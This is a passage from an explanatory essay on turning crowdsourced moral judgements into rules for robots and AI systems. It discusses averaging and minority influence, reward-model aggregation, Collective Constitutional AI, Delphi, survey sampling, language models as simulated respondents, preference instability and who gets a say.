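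Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge this weakness but expect much of the noise to cancel out, and they cite the hope that individuals' moral mistakes will be "washed out in the aggregate". But averaging treats a sincere minority view the same way as a mistaken click.

*Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), a study of how people would allocate kidneys, concludes that aggregated preferences can't represent a population when the individual models are inaccurate. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022) extends the theory behind the guarantee to more ways of comparing options, but leaves open whether voters could gain by lying.

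### What averaging does to a minority

Suppose 60 people give urgent mail a weight of +1 in favour of entering, and 40 give it a weight of −1. The average is (60 − 40)/100 = 0.2. Since this is above zero, the robot enters every time, exactly as it would if all 100 people had favoured entering. The 40 never get their way, even though the average is only 0.2.

In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) analysed this problem for dilemmas with many features. In their model, the population consists of a majority and a minority, the members of each group share the same views, everyone's weights have the same overall size, and the dilemmas are random. The two groups' weights point in different directions, and the average lies between them. The minority therefore wins some of the disputed cases, but a smaller fraction than its share of the population.

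This table applies their model to a minority of 40% and one of 20%.

| Share of all cases on which the groups disagree | Disputes won by a 40% minority | Disputes won by a 20% minority |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 37% | 16% |
| 83% | 26% | 6% |
| 94% | 11% | 2% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% |

So the minority loses the most influence when the groups are furthest apart, which is when it most needs protection.

Even so, averaging honestly reported weights can serve a minority better than voting on each case separately. If there were two groups and everyone within each group agreed, the larger group would win every disputed vote. Feffer and colleagues note that taking the median of each weight has the same result in their model.

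Averaging gets worse when people answer strategically. The researchers prove that the majority can report weights that make the average match its own true preferences exactly, whatever weights the minority reports. In the first row of the table, a 60% majority could do this by exaggerating its differences from the minority, which would then win none of the disputes instead of 37%. An outcome is stable if neither group could gain by changing its answers. The majority wins every case in any stable outcome, but no stable outcome exists if the groups are similar in size and almost completely opposed.

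Visitors to the Moral Machine are unlikely to calculate like this, but an organised group might try if it knew that its answers would control thousands of delivery robots. Feffer and colleagues argue informally that people wouldn't need to coordinate if they knew the sizes of the groups and the direction of the average. The assumption that each group is uniform is less realistic. The researchers say the problems would persist with more varied groups, but their theorems don't cover such groups.

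Feffer and colleagues also discuss a *random dictatorship*, in which the system applies the preferences of one randomly chosen person. A 40% minority then wins 40% of disputes on average, and nobody benefits from lying about their preferences. But one person's odd views could decide a serious case.

Grouping people before a vote can hide minorities completely. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026), which studies collective consent, treats 137 countries as voters in one of its datasets. Each country has 24 weights, estimated from the answers that visitors from that country gave on the Moral Machine. If 60% of visitors in every country held one view and 40% the opposite, the countries would vote 137 to 0 for the majority view. The study excludes countries whose models were less than 50% accurate on the data used to fit them. This is a low bar, because guessing between two outcomes would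 be right half the time.

### Hidden differences between raters

Developers can aggregate people's judgements without choosing a voting rule. To train a chatbot, they often ask many people which of two responses is better, pool the answers, and use them to fit a *reward model*, which scores each response. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) calls this "the hidden ballot in the loss function". The loss function is the formula that training minimises.

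Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that the standard method ranks options by the Borda count voting rule when there is hidden context. Hidden context is anything that influences the answers but isn't available to the model, such as who the rater is.

The method assumes that

chance of preferring A to B = e^(u(A)) / (e^(u(A)) + e^(u(B)))

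where u is an option's score. Software looks for the scores that make the recorded answers most probable. At the best fit, the model's prediction of how often each option beats the others, on average, matches how often it really does. A higher score always means a higher predicted average, so the scores must put the options in order of their real averages.

In the elevator vote, 60% of people prefer asking to entering and 65% prefer asking to yielding, an average of 62.5% for asking. The averages are 47.5% for yielding and 40% for entering. Multiplying these averages by 200 gives the Borda totals of 125, 95 and 80.

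The model ranks the behaviours correctly but gets the sizes of the majorities wrong. With one score per behaviour, its best fit predicts that about 65% of people prefer asking to entering and about 60% prefer asking to yielding, when the real figures are about 60% and 65% respectively. The error arises because the model treats the votes as the choices of one slightly inconsistent person, whereas the voters hold three different rankings, each consistent in itself.

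The theorem assumes that data are unlimited, that every pair is compared equally often, and that each option's score can vary independently of the others. Real reward models usually calculate scores from shared features. Halpern and colleagues report that a model with linear weights can then rank B above A even though every rater prefers A to B, because the same weights must also fit many other comparisons.

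Comparisons also leave out how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less, which slightly helps the majority and badly hurts those who need the money. Suppose that showing the information takes one unit of benefit from each of 80 people and gives 20 units to each of 20 others. Showing it would lose a vote by 80 to 20, even though it would produce a net gain of 320 units.

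The same could happen at the elevator if most respondents can take the stairs and the software doesn't know who can't. Standard preference learning ranks options by their average benefit if the hidden differences between people are random and similar for every option. But Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover that ranking from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. They also caution that giving strong preferences more weight could let the most extreme people decide the outcome.

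Collecting slightly more information can help. If each person compares yielding with asking only once, an even split could mean that everyone is indifferent or that the two halves feel strongly in opposite directions. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that, under certain conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the kinds of voters and how common each kind is. Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest that software estimate a range of scores for each option, so that designers can see where hidden differences matter.

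### Agreement across opinion groups

Designers can look for statements that people who otherwise disagree all accept, instead of choosing a winner. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) used this approach to write principles for a chatbot. The AI company Anthropic ran the experiment with the Collective Intelligence Project, which tests ways of involving the public in decisions about AI.

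The study recruited 1,002 American adults, representative by age, gender, income and region, but excluded people unfamiliar with generative AI. Participants used Polis to vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on statements about how an AI should behave, and could then add their own. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators removed duplicates and unsuitable entries, leaving 275 statements.

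Software then placed the participants on a two-dimensional *opinion map*, with people who had voted alike close together, and divided them into two groups. The published sizes of the groups, 708 and 386, add up to 1,094, more than the reported number of participants. For each statement, the researchers calculated its *group-aware consensus* by multiplying the estimated shares of the groups that agreed with it:

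consensus = share agreeing in group A × share agreeing in group B

Suppose group A has 65 people and group B has 35, and the two statements in this illustrative table are about the delivery robot.

| Statement | Group A agrees | Group B agrees | Everyone | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The robot should explain why it is in a hurry | 88% | 84% | 87% | 0.74 |
| The robot may ask people to leave the elevator | 97% | 67% | 87% | 0.65 |

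The statements would tie in an ordinary vote, but the one that both groups support gets a higher consensus score. Only the explanation would pass Huang and colleagues' cutoff, which was effectively 0.723. They chose this cutoff so that their public constitution would contain 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process still involves a kind of majority rule. This is only partly fair, because a bare majority isn't enough. A statement fails if more than about 28% of either group don't agree with it, even when the other group is unanimous. But this protects only groups that appear on the map. If wheelchair users are 2% of the sample and mostly vote like everyone else, they won't form a group, and the score won't reflect their united opposition to a rule about elevators.

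The score also depends on the number of groups. If 90% of every group agrees with a statement, it scores 0.81 with two groups and 0.59 with five. A cutoff chosen for one map may therefore be far too strict for another.

To test the result, the researchers trained two otherwise identical models, one with the public constitution and one with Anthropic's. About half of the ideas in the two documents overlapped, but the public version emphasised objectivity and accessibility for people with disabilities more. The models performed almost equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics. The public model showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of a standard test, including disability.

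These results show that developers can train a model on publicly chosen principles without making it less capable, but they don't show that the model follows those principles, which Huang and colleagues had no direct way to measure. According to *C3AI* (2025), how far such models follow a given principle was still unexplored. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Alignment Assemblies* therefore claims too much when it says that this experiment and one with OpenAI showed that "democracy can do a good job deciding how to govern AI".

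The method also leaves the hardest conflicts unresolved. It drops statements that divide the groups, and because it checks each remaining statement on its own, two approved principles can still conflict, as the ones about urgent medicine and medical help do. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left such trade-offs to the model.

### Do people agree on rules for a care robot?

Another approach is to turn only widely shared verdicts into rules and leave the disputed cases open. An online survey tested this for a care robot whose patient, Annie, refuses her medicine. The researchers described eight conditions she might develop without it, from slightly impaired vision to acute schizophrenia. For each condition, respondents marked which of 12 actions the robot may take. Six of the actions, such as texting her doctor, affected her privacy, and the other six, such as turning off her television,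 affected her autonomy. The researchers kept the answers of 223 Americans after excluding some respondents, including those who failed comprehension questions.

For about half of the 96 combinations of action and condition, more than 75% of respondents gave the same verdict. The researchers turned the clearest results into five rules:

- The robot should always repeat its request that Annie take the medicine.
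- It should never physically restrain her.
- It should always do something if she risks acute schizophrenia.
- If she risks one of the three most severe conditions, it should record her decision and inform her doctor or a person she trusts.
- It should never restrict her autonomy over one of the less severe conditions.

The first two rules are easy to encode and seem sensible, but a 75% threshold is well short of the researchers' aim of finding rules that almost everyone accepted. Up to 55 of the 223 respondents could reject a verdict that met it. Random sampling error alone would add an uncertainty of about six percentage points either way.

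The survey also gives some evidence about why people disagreed. Respondents ranked the actions by how much they violated Annie's privacy or autonomy. On a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement), the rankings scored 0.37 for privacy and 0.64 for autonomy. These different views of how intrusive the actions were don't seem to explain the different verdicts, because agreement didn't increase when the researchers took each person's own ranking into account. The researchers had also screened out people who misread the cases, so much of the remaining disagreement was probably moral.

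Respondents were divided over minor breaches of privacy when the condition was mild and over the most serious breaches when it was severe. More data would measure these divisions more precisely but wouldn't remove them. The developers could ask Annie in advance what she wants in those cases, or have the robot call a person. The robot would still need a fallback action in the meantime, and respondents agreed that doing nothing was unacceptable if she was at risk of acute schizophrenia.

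## Generalising to new cases, people and times

*Generalisation* is the use of a specification on cases, people or times that nobody sampled. A working robot relies on it constantly, because a survey covers a few situations, a limited group of people and a few days or weeks. The judgements people gave can fail to fit what the robot meets in three ways:

- A *case gap* opens when the robot meets a situation unlike those people judged.
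- A *people gap* opens when the robot affects people whose views differ from the respondents' views.
- A *time gap* opens when the respondents would no longer give the same answers.

Closing one gap does not close the others. If everyone in a building answered the elevator survey, there would be no people gap until a visitor arrived, but the robot would still have no guidance on what to do during a fire alarm.

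### An emergency without a feature

The weighted elevator model has only two features, urgency and the wheelchair, so it couldn't take account of the bleeding man. If the robot had urgent mail and the woman waiting were having a severe asthma attack, the model would again give an approval of 0.62, and the robot would go first.

The emergency is an *omitted feature*, something that would change people's judgement but that the model doesn't include. Collecting more answers about the original states wouldn't help. With 5,000 respondents, the 95% interval around 62% would narrow to about 61% to 63%, but the robot would still leave the woman behind.

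The model generalises better to new combinations of features it already includes. If nobody had judged urgent mail and a wheelchair together, it could still calculate 0.18 from the answers to the other three combinations. That estimate is right only if the features combine as the formula assumes, but a few new answers would be enough to check it.

A feature can also be too coarse. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Borg and colleagues (2020) turned lay judgements into weights that help an algorithm choose between patients. They advise against using those weights in a real kidney exchange, partly because they tested only two values for attributes such as age.

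Sometimes a new case offers an option that people were not asked about. In *Accounting for Context*, Szabo and Modgil (2025) imagine that people have judged a simulated crash in a tunnel and said that a self-driving car should swerve into the wall, probably killing its passenger, to save three pedestrians. The real tunnel turns out to be wide enough for the car to scrape along the wall, which could injure the passenger and seriously injure one pedestrian. Given this option, people who thought the passenger had to be sacrificed may no longer think so.

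Szabo and Modgil propose giving a moral theory less weight when the context makes it unreliable. In their example, a small firefighting robot can save either an unconscious patient or a stock of insulin that many diabetics will need if a military blockade continues. The robot can't predict well whether the blockade will continue, so they reduce the weight of the utilitarian score for the insulin and leave it unchanged for the patient.

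This can make the robot choose an option that every theory ranks lower. Suppose, unlike in Szabo and Modgil's example, that two theories both favour the insulin, one by 10 points to 9 and the other by 2 to 1. With equal weights, the insulin wins by 6 to 5. If the weight of the theory with the higher scores drops to 0.1 for the insulin only, the insulin scores 2.8 and saving the patient still scores 5, so the robot saves the patient. Szabo and Modgil accept such results and compare them to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined. It seems simpler to put the uncertainty into the forecast. If the blockade may end soon, the insulin will save fewer lives on average, so its utilitarian score should fall.

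### Finding features in people's answers

Designers don't have to list every feature themselves. Morlat, Nahon and colleagues (2025), in *Morality is Contextual*, present a system called COMETH that looks for features in judged scenarios:

1. The researchers divided 101 people into six groups, each of which judged 50 written scenarios. The 300 scenarios covered six actions, including stealing, euthanasia and lying out of self-interest. Participants could blame the person, support them or stay neutral.
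2. For each action, software put scenarios with a similar spread of answers into one cluster.
3. A language model looked for short yes-or-no features that set a cluster apart, such as explicit consent in cases of euthanasia, and the software estimated a weight for each.
4. For a new scenario, the features determined the most likely cluster, and that cluster's most common answer became the prediction.

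COMETH's predictions matched the majority answer about 60% of the time, compared with about 30% when the researchers asked the same language models directly. The 30% is a very low baseline, because choosing at random among the three answers would match about a third of the time. One of the models reached 64% without COMETH when given its best prompt. COMETH did better on euthanasia and killing to protect someone than on theft and illegal protest, which divided people more.

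The majority answers are uncertain too, because only about 17 people judged each scenario. In the researchers' worked example, a farmer shoots a stranger who is walking towards his barn late at night. The published percentages are consistent with 10 of 17 people supporting the farmer, so support in the wider population could plausibly be between 36% and 78%. COMETH chose the right cluster, but it recorded "Armed attacker" as a feature, although nothing in the scenario indicates that the stranger was armed. A robot that mistook an unarmed person for an armed attacker in camera images could do serious harm.

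COMETH can find only features that vary among the scenarios people judged. If someone writes an elevator scenario with an asthma attack, it may learn that medical need matters. If nobody does, it misses that feature, as the weighted model does.

### Delphi

The largest attempt to extend crowd judgements to new situations is Delphi, a language model that the Allen Institute for AI released in October 2021. A user could type almost any situation, such as "helping a friend spread fake news", and get a short verdict, such as "it's bad". If this worked reliably, a designer wouldn't need a list of features.

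*Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes the training data as 1.7 million crowdsourced judgements drawn from four earlier datasets. The number of separate human judgements is probably much smaller, because the researchers used software to produce variants. For example, they changed "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" to say that doing so is rude, which gave Delphi a statement to reject. They also rephrased situations as questions and combined actions with different contexts.

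Delphi scored 92.8% on 1,000 unseen test examples, against 79.5% for GPT-4 and 60.2% for GPT-3. The scores are the percentage of answers that at least two of three crowdworkers judged plausible. The test examples came from the same datasets as the training examples, so Delphi's score shows that it could handle new sentences of a familiar kind. GPT-3's score rose to 82.8% when its prompt included some examples, which suggests that part of Delphi's lead came from knowing how these datasets phrase their verdicts.

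For a better test of the case gap, the researchers wrote 259 situations by adding context to simple actions. Delphi classified killing a bear as wrong, killing one to save a child as okay, and killing one to please a child as wrong. When added context changed people's judgement, Delphi's output always moved in the same direction, and it matched the size of the change 74.5% of the time. No table of states could have tracked people's judgements across new situations in this way.

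Delphi's failures were often on cases that people find easy:

- Visitors to the website soon got it to produce racist, sexist and pro-genocidal verdicts. According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, a disclaimer appeared within days.
- It called spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's own children okay.
- It struggled with illegal acts. Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* quotes the team as saying that being in a hurry should never excuse running a red light. An emergency might, and a delivery robot has to draw the same distinction.
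- It called eating with the left hand in India normal, although many people there find it offensive.
- Given 8,094 statements that a certain group has a certain human right, it rejected 1.3%. For groups defined by wealth or class, such as poor people, it rejected about 6%.

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021), in *A Word on Machine Ethics*, argue that the Delphi project was flawed from the start. Some of their objections concern the data. Delphi's verdicts mixed morality with medical advice (drinking soy milk with a soy allergy is "bad") and religious rules. Much of the text came from Reddit, and the annotators whose backgrounds were known were mostly white Americans. Short texts also leave out context and can be ambiguous. For instance, "stabbing someone with a cheeseburger", one of Delphi's examples, could mean using a cheeseburger as the weapon or stabbing someone who has one.

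Their deeper objection is that Delphi turned a description into a prescription. A survey that finds most people in a region hostile to Roma describes a prejudice, but a machine trained on the same answers would label the hostility acceptable, and anyone who relied on it would be following the prejudice. Talat and colleagues contrast this with a contest to guess the weight of an ox. The average guess was very close to the actual weight, which someone could check, but averaging prejudices doesn't make them more accurate.

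I think this objection is right about a robot that acts on the predictions, but it doesn't count against research that only predicts people's judgements. Jiang and colleagues now present Delphi mainly as such research. They say it predicts the judgements of US participants, acknowledge that its data came from a "limited slice" of people, and write that it "certainly is not ready" to guide everyday ethical decisions.

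Jiang and colleagues still defend starting from people's judgements, because it leaves less room for the researchers' own values. They cite the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 finding moral principles by looking for patterns in many people's judgements. Rawls later added that principles of justice must also correct those judgements, a back-and-forth method known as *reflective equilibrium*. Jiang and colleagues tried a simple version by combining Delphi with ten moral rules, such as "do not kill". Accuracy rose by 3.7% on provocative questions from the website and fell by 2.0% on ordinary ones. Adding rules concedes a good deal to the critics, because someone has to choose them, and it can't be the crowd whose errors they are meant to correct.

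### What a website's visitors can represent

Many of these projects depend on people who chose to take part, as the Moral Machine's visitors did. Such a *self-selected sample* can show that a view exists and reveal features and objections that the designers missed. Researchers can also use it for experiments that randomly assign visitors to different versions of a question. But the sample can't show how common a view is among people who didn't take part.

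Reweighting corrects for measured differences between the sample and the population. Suppose 100 visitors say whether the robot may go first when it carries urgent mail. Of the 80 who are under 40, 70% approve, and of the 20 who are older, 30% approve, which makes overall approval 62%. If half of the population is older, the researchers can count each older visitor four times as heavily as each younger one. Approval then falls to 50%, which is no longer a majority. Reweighting also reduces precision, because the weighted sample is only about as informative as an unweighted random sample of 64 people.

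The correction assumes that older visitors answer like older people in general. Suppose half of all older people would never visit a website about robots, and only 10% of that half approve. True approval is then 20% among older people and 45% in the whole population, but the weighted estimate would stay at 50% even with a million visitors. Reweighting also can't correct for the absence of a group, such as wheelchair users, if none of its members answered the survey.

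Designers also have to decide which population to represent. Even a perfect national sample would be a poor guide to how one hospital's elevators should treat the patients and nurses who use them every day. Freedman and colleagues similarly say that a real kidney exchange should consult patients, donors, surgeons and other hospital staff. Randomly inviting people who are affected, and helping those who find the survey hard to use, would do more to close the gap between the people surveyed and the people affected than recruiting a larger crowd of volunteers.

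### Language models as substitute respondents

Some researchers use language models to simulate survey respondents. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models match people by giving the models questions from earlier studies about which of two patients should get a kidney. In one test, each model went through the same 14 pairs of patients 60 times. People went against the majority in 17.3% of answers, while the rate for models ranged from 0.24% for Llama 3.3 (two answers out of 840) to 6.19% for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

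If this happened in the elevator survey, a 62–38 split could look almost unanimous, and the designer wouldn't know that more than a third of people object. The simulated majority might also favour the option that most people reject. In a test with eight kinds of patients, 289 people generally gave more weight to age than to drinking habits, while many models did the reverse. Two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, whereas people sometimes preferred an older one if the younger drank heavily and had a history of cancer. Models and people agreed closely when one patient was clearly the better choice, which a designer could have judged without a survey, but often disagreed when there were good reasons on both sides.

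People also express indecision more often than models do. When the researchers added the option of flipping a coin, people used it in all kinds of cases, but the models rarely did. Replacing the coin flip with "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" made little difference for most of the models.

Indecision is useful to a designer if the survey records the reason for it. A respondent who thinks yielding and going first are equally good at the elevator would accept either. Another may want to know what the mail contains, in which case the robot should find out before it acts. A third may think both options are wrong and want a different one. If the survey forces all three to choose, the designer can't see these reasons in the totals.

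Training on human answers helps language models predict people's choices, but only to a limited extent. The researchers fine-tuned four models on 30 choices from each of 132 people and tested them on ten more choices per person. The best model's accuracy rose from 58% to 77%, or from 45% to 66% when flipping a coin was an option. A simple decision tree trained on the same answers scored 78% and 64%, so the language model's wider knowledge added almost nothing. The fine-tuned models did flip coins, but more than 60% of those flips were for cases where the person had made a choice, and the models missed more than 75% of the cases where the person hadn't.

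Newer models may do better, since those in the study date from 2024 and 2025. Comparing many answers from one model with the answers of a population is also debatable, though Dickerson and colleagues reply that this is the right comparison when a single system makes all the recommendations. To replace a survey, someone would instead ask the model to imitate many different people. The researchers tried something similar by showing models a few of a person's earlier choices, but the models still couldn't reproduce that person's preferences.

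### When people change their answers

Real respondents aren't perfectly consistent either. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people the same questions about kidney patients in repeated sessions. The answers changed enough that the researchers warned AI tools built on them might make decisions that don't match people's values, but each study had fewer than 50 participants.

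Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) repeated the approach on a larger scale in *Moral Change or Noise?*. Of the 1,410 people who took part, 404 passed the attention checks and completed at least three of the five sessions, which together took up to two weeks. Each session had 60 pairs of patients, described by eight features such as years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, in a new order and layout each time.

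On average, people departed from their own more common answer between 6% and 20% of the time, more often when a pair involved difficult trade-offs. Someone who does this 20% of the time will give different answers on two randomly chosen occasions about a third of the time. Tossing a coin would give a departure rate of only about 34% to 38%, because departures are counted from whichever answer is more common. The hardest pairs therefore produced over half as many departures as guessing would. The true rates may be higher, since the people who returned for several sessions were probably more careful than those who dropped out.

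A reversal can be an *error*, such as a slip from tiredness, or a *revision*, a change of mind. Suppose two people each judge the same elevator case six times. One lets the robot go first in her first three answers and forbids it in the last three, while the other alternates. Both permit it half the time, but the first person has probably changed her mind, so the robot should follow her later answers. The second seems undecided.

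The study offers some evidence that reversals aren't only careless clicks. People were less consistent when they found a pair difficult, relied on more features or took longer to answer. The researchers also fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session. The further apart two sessions were, the less the models agreed, as one would expect if people were changing their minds, but the correlation was weak (−0.12). Each model's eight weights were estimated from 60 answers, so they would vary somewhat between sessions even if the person hadn't changed.

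Keswani and colleagues then split participants by how stable their answers and their models were. The 147 people who were stable on both measures relied on fewer features over time, perhaps because they were getting tired or had worked out what mattered to them. The 153 who were unstable on both kept changing how much weight they gave each feature. The researchers conclude that choices alone can't show why people change, and recommend asking for their reasons.

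Instability made people harder to predict. When the researchers trained models on individuals' own answers, one common type of model had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the 153 unstable people than for the 147 stable ones. With a language model trained on everyone's answers, the difference was 5 points. Some of this difference is inevitable, because no model can predict random answers. More tellingly, in three of four tests, models of the unstable group became less accurate as more questions passed since their training, though growing fatigue could have the same effect.

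Two weeks is also too short to show how a society's norms change. Talat and colleagues point to slavery and homophobia, which many Americans once accepted and most now reject. A larger survey when those views were accepted would only have measured the prejudice more precisely. A robot that stays in service for years therefore needs a dated specification and a plan for surveying people again.

### Whether the model reasons as people do

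A model can predict people's choices well without using their reasons. This matters most for new cases, because two models that agree on every sampled case can disagree on the next one.

*Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* reports interviews about kidney allocation. Some participants used thresholds, caring whether a patient had any dependants but not how many. Others used *tallying*, counting the features that favour each patient and choosing the one with more. One participant objected to AI making these decisions because "they don't think like a human".

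A model that gives each additional child the same weight will misrepresent people who use a threshold. Suppose someone gives one point to a patient with any children and none to a patient without. The straight line that best fits these scores for patients with zero to three children rises by 0.3 points per child. The gap between one child and three is then twice the gap between none and one, although this person scores patients with one child and three children the same.

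*Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) proposes a model with two steps. The model first learns a rule for simplifying each feature, such as ignoring it, applying a threshold, or giving each further unit less weight than the last. The rule for one feature can depend on the same patient's other features, so the model could learn that someone counts dependants only for patients who have waited several years. A fixed rule, such as tallying or a weighted sum, then combines the simplified features into a choice. The paper reports that such models predict kidney-allocation choices at least as accurately as earlier models, and people can read the rules.

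Accurate predictions don't prove that the model has found someone's real reasoning. If every patient in the survey had either no children or one, a threshold rule and a linear rule would fit the answers equally well. The model also requires that swapping the order of two patients never changes the choice. Cousins and colleagues acknowledge that their requirements partly describe how people ought to decide. A robot that meets these requirements may improve on human behaviour, but it reproduces that behaviour less faithfully. Researchers could check the model directly by showing respondents the learned rule and a new case where it and a plausible alternative give different verdicts, then asking which verdict they endorse.

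### Where more answers help

Some of these problems shrink as the sample grows, and others need a different kind of data.

| Problem | Would more answers of the same kind fix it? | What else could help |
|---|---|---|
| Few people judged each case | Yes | |
| The model has no feature for an emergency | No | Ask people for exceptions, then collect judgements on them |
| The people who took part differ from those who stayed away | No | Invite affected people at random |
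| Respondents make careless mistakes | Partly, because random mistakes average out | Let people review and correct their answers |
| Respondents change their minds | No | Ask again later, and ask why |
| The model treats a threshold as a straight line | No | Allow thresholds, and sample cases on both sides |

The benefit of more data diminished quickly for Delphi, which reached 86.9% accuracy with only 0.1% of its training examples and 93.2% with all of them. Jiang and colleagues later selected about 78,000 questions that visitors had typed into the website, many of them about gender, race and other identities, and had people correct Delphi's answers. After training on these as well as the original 1.7 million judgements, the model rejected 0.7% of the human rights statements instead of 1.3%. The much smaller set was so effective because its questions came from people who had been looking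 for Delphi's mistakes.

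## Whether a crowd's judgement should decide what a machine does

Suppose researchers have carefully surveyed everyone who uses a building, and 62 out of 100 people say the delivery robot may enter the elevator first when its mail is urgent. Whether the robot should then do so is a separate question. The argument that it should goes like this:

1. People affected by a system should have a say in how it behaves.
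2. The judgements that researchers elicit from people express what those people hold to be right.
3. Where people don't agree on a moral theory, a fair combination of their judgements is the best available guide to what is right.
4. The system should therefore follow that combination.

Someone could accept the first three statements and still reject the conclusion. People may be entitled to a say in what a machine does without being entitled to make the final decision, and a crowd's judgement may be the best guide available but still too unreliable to act on when mistakes are dangerous.

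### Who gets a say

The claim that affected people should have a say rests on fairness. The person at the elevator has to put up with a robot they didn't choose. Seth Baum's *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) compares this idea to the American slogan "no taxation without representation". Public involvement may also have a practical benefit. Rose's *Toward Representative AI Governance* (2026) says that nearly 8 in 10 Americans think the government urgently needs to pursue AI regulation, but few agree on whom to trust with it. Rose expects public involvement to restore some of that trust. If he is right, companies and governments have a good reason to consult people, though people may trust a process that listens to them even if they don't control its outcome.

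Baum objects that society has no single ethical view for a machine to find. Designers have to decide whose views count (*standing*), how to identify those views (*measurement*) and how to combine them (*aggregation*). They can't leave these decisions to the machine or to a vote, because even a vote on who may vote needs an initial set of voters. For example, women in the United States and elsewhere gained the vote because men voted to give it to them.

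Standing, or whose views are counted, can change what a machine does even in ordinary situations. Baum describes a self-driving car that learns how fast to drive from its occupants. Driving fast saves them time but exposes everyone else to pollution. He cites a study in which the energy efficiency of self-driving cars varied by 13% depending on how they were programmed. A delivery robot that learned only from the company that owned it would be similarly biased against people waiting for the elevator.

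Children are an obvious omission from the crowd, since about a quarter of the world's population is under 15. Suppose 75 adults and 25 children use the building, and 45 of the adults (60%) would let the robot go first. If only 3 of the children agree, overall approval is 48%. Baum thinks leaving children out may not matter much if their parents' views are counted, because parents care deeply about them. That is probably true of serious harms, but a parent may not know that the robot frightens their child.

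Animals and future people can't answer a survey. Baum gives the example of robots that manage livestock. If these robots learned their values only from humans, they could continue the cruelty of factory farming or make it worse. Researchers could observe the animals' behaviour or scan their brains, but they would have to make sweeping assumptions to turn the results into a view about how a farm should run. The alternative is a *proxy*, someone who answers on another's behalf. Somebody then has to choose the proxy and decide how much the proxy's vote counts. If a farm with 10 workers and 5,000 hens gave each of them one vote, the hens' proxy would win every vote.

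A defender of crowds can reply that every alternative has the same problem. If an engineer writes the rules alone, only the engineer has standing, as Baum points out, and an incomplete crowd may well be fairer than one person. This is a reason to ask more people, but it doesn't make the result binding on those who were left out. Rules can also protect the interests of people who can't judge them. For example, an elevator policy can forbid the robot to move while a toddler is standing in the doorway.

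### What an answer expresses

The second claim, that elicited judgements express what people believe is right, also has a sensible basis. People usually know their own convictions better than a designer does, and asking them can correct the designer's assumptions.

One person can hold several views. Baum imagines an environmentalist who drives fast. Her car will speed if it learns from her driving, but save energy if it learns from a questionnaire about how she ought to drive. Both methods are easy to build, and a designer could claim that either one finds her true view. Choosing a method is therefore a moral decision, because a designer can pick the one that produces the outcome they prefer.

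Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how much people discount future gains and losses, in which annual rates ranged from −6% to infinity. At −6%, a harm of 100 units ten years from now counts as about 186 units today, while at an infinite rate it counts as nothing. The studies covered different kinds of gains and losses, but much of the variation seems to come from how researchers measured people's preferences.

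Some writers on AI would therefore use *idealised* views, meaning what people would want after thinking everything through. The best-known version is coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal for a superintelligent AI to work out what humanity would want if people knew more and had reflected longer. Baum doubts that reflection reliably improves people's views. He cites the philosopher Benatar, who reasoned that having children is wrong, which implies that humanity should die out.

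One philosopher is weak evidence, and Baum accepts that nobody may know how typical such cases are. The example also depends on the moral view that common sense is right and Benatar is wrong, and that view doesn't come from a survey. But it does show that designers who idealise people's views would still have to decide how long people should reflect, and whether they should do it alone or in a group, where they might learn from each other or fall into groupthink.

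A more modest reply is to measure people's views in several ways and rely on the results only when they agree. Researchers could ask how the robot should behave, watch how people treat human couriers who are in a hurry, and repeat the question after a discussion. If all three results agree, the answer probably expresses a conviction; otherwise, the designer has no clear instruction to follow. Individuals' answers are unstable over even a couple of weeks, which is another reason to repeat the question.

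Even if each person's view is measured accurately, the combined result may express a view that no one holds. Many people have *protected values*, which they refuse to trade for anything else. One person at the elevator may believe that a robot must never order a human to leave, while another believes that urgent medicine must never wait. A rule that lets the robot order people out on half of its medical trips would violate both beliefs. Baum notes that a program measuring the strength of such views could find two opposing views of infinite strength. Capping that strength would make it possible to add the views together, but it would misrepresent the people who hold them.

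Grouping people can also reverse the result. Suppose a building has three floors with 20 people each. On each of two floors, 11 people want the robot to go first, and on the third only 2 do. If each floor has one vote, the robot goes first by two votes to one, although 36 of the 60 people object. Baum compares this to the American presidential elections of 2000 and 2016, in which the candidate with more individual votes lost in the electoral college.

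One could answer that a compromise doesn't have to express anybody's conviction. Losing voters, for example, accept an election because the procedure was fair. This is a good answer, but it shifts the authority behind the robot's instructions to the procedure, which people would need to know and accept beforehand. Visitors who click through dilemmas on a website have not agreed to be bound by the combined result.

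A fair procedure also has to withstand attempts to bias it. Baum's *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* considers how to counter manipulation through ethics and governance. Because this is difficult, Baum also raises the possibility of basing a machine's ethics on something other than society's combined views.

### Accepted and acceptable

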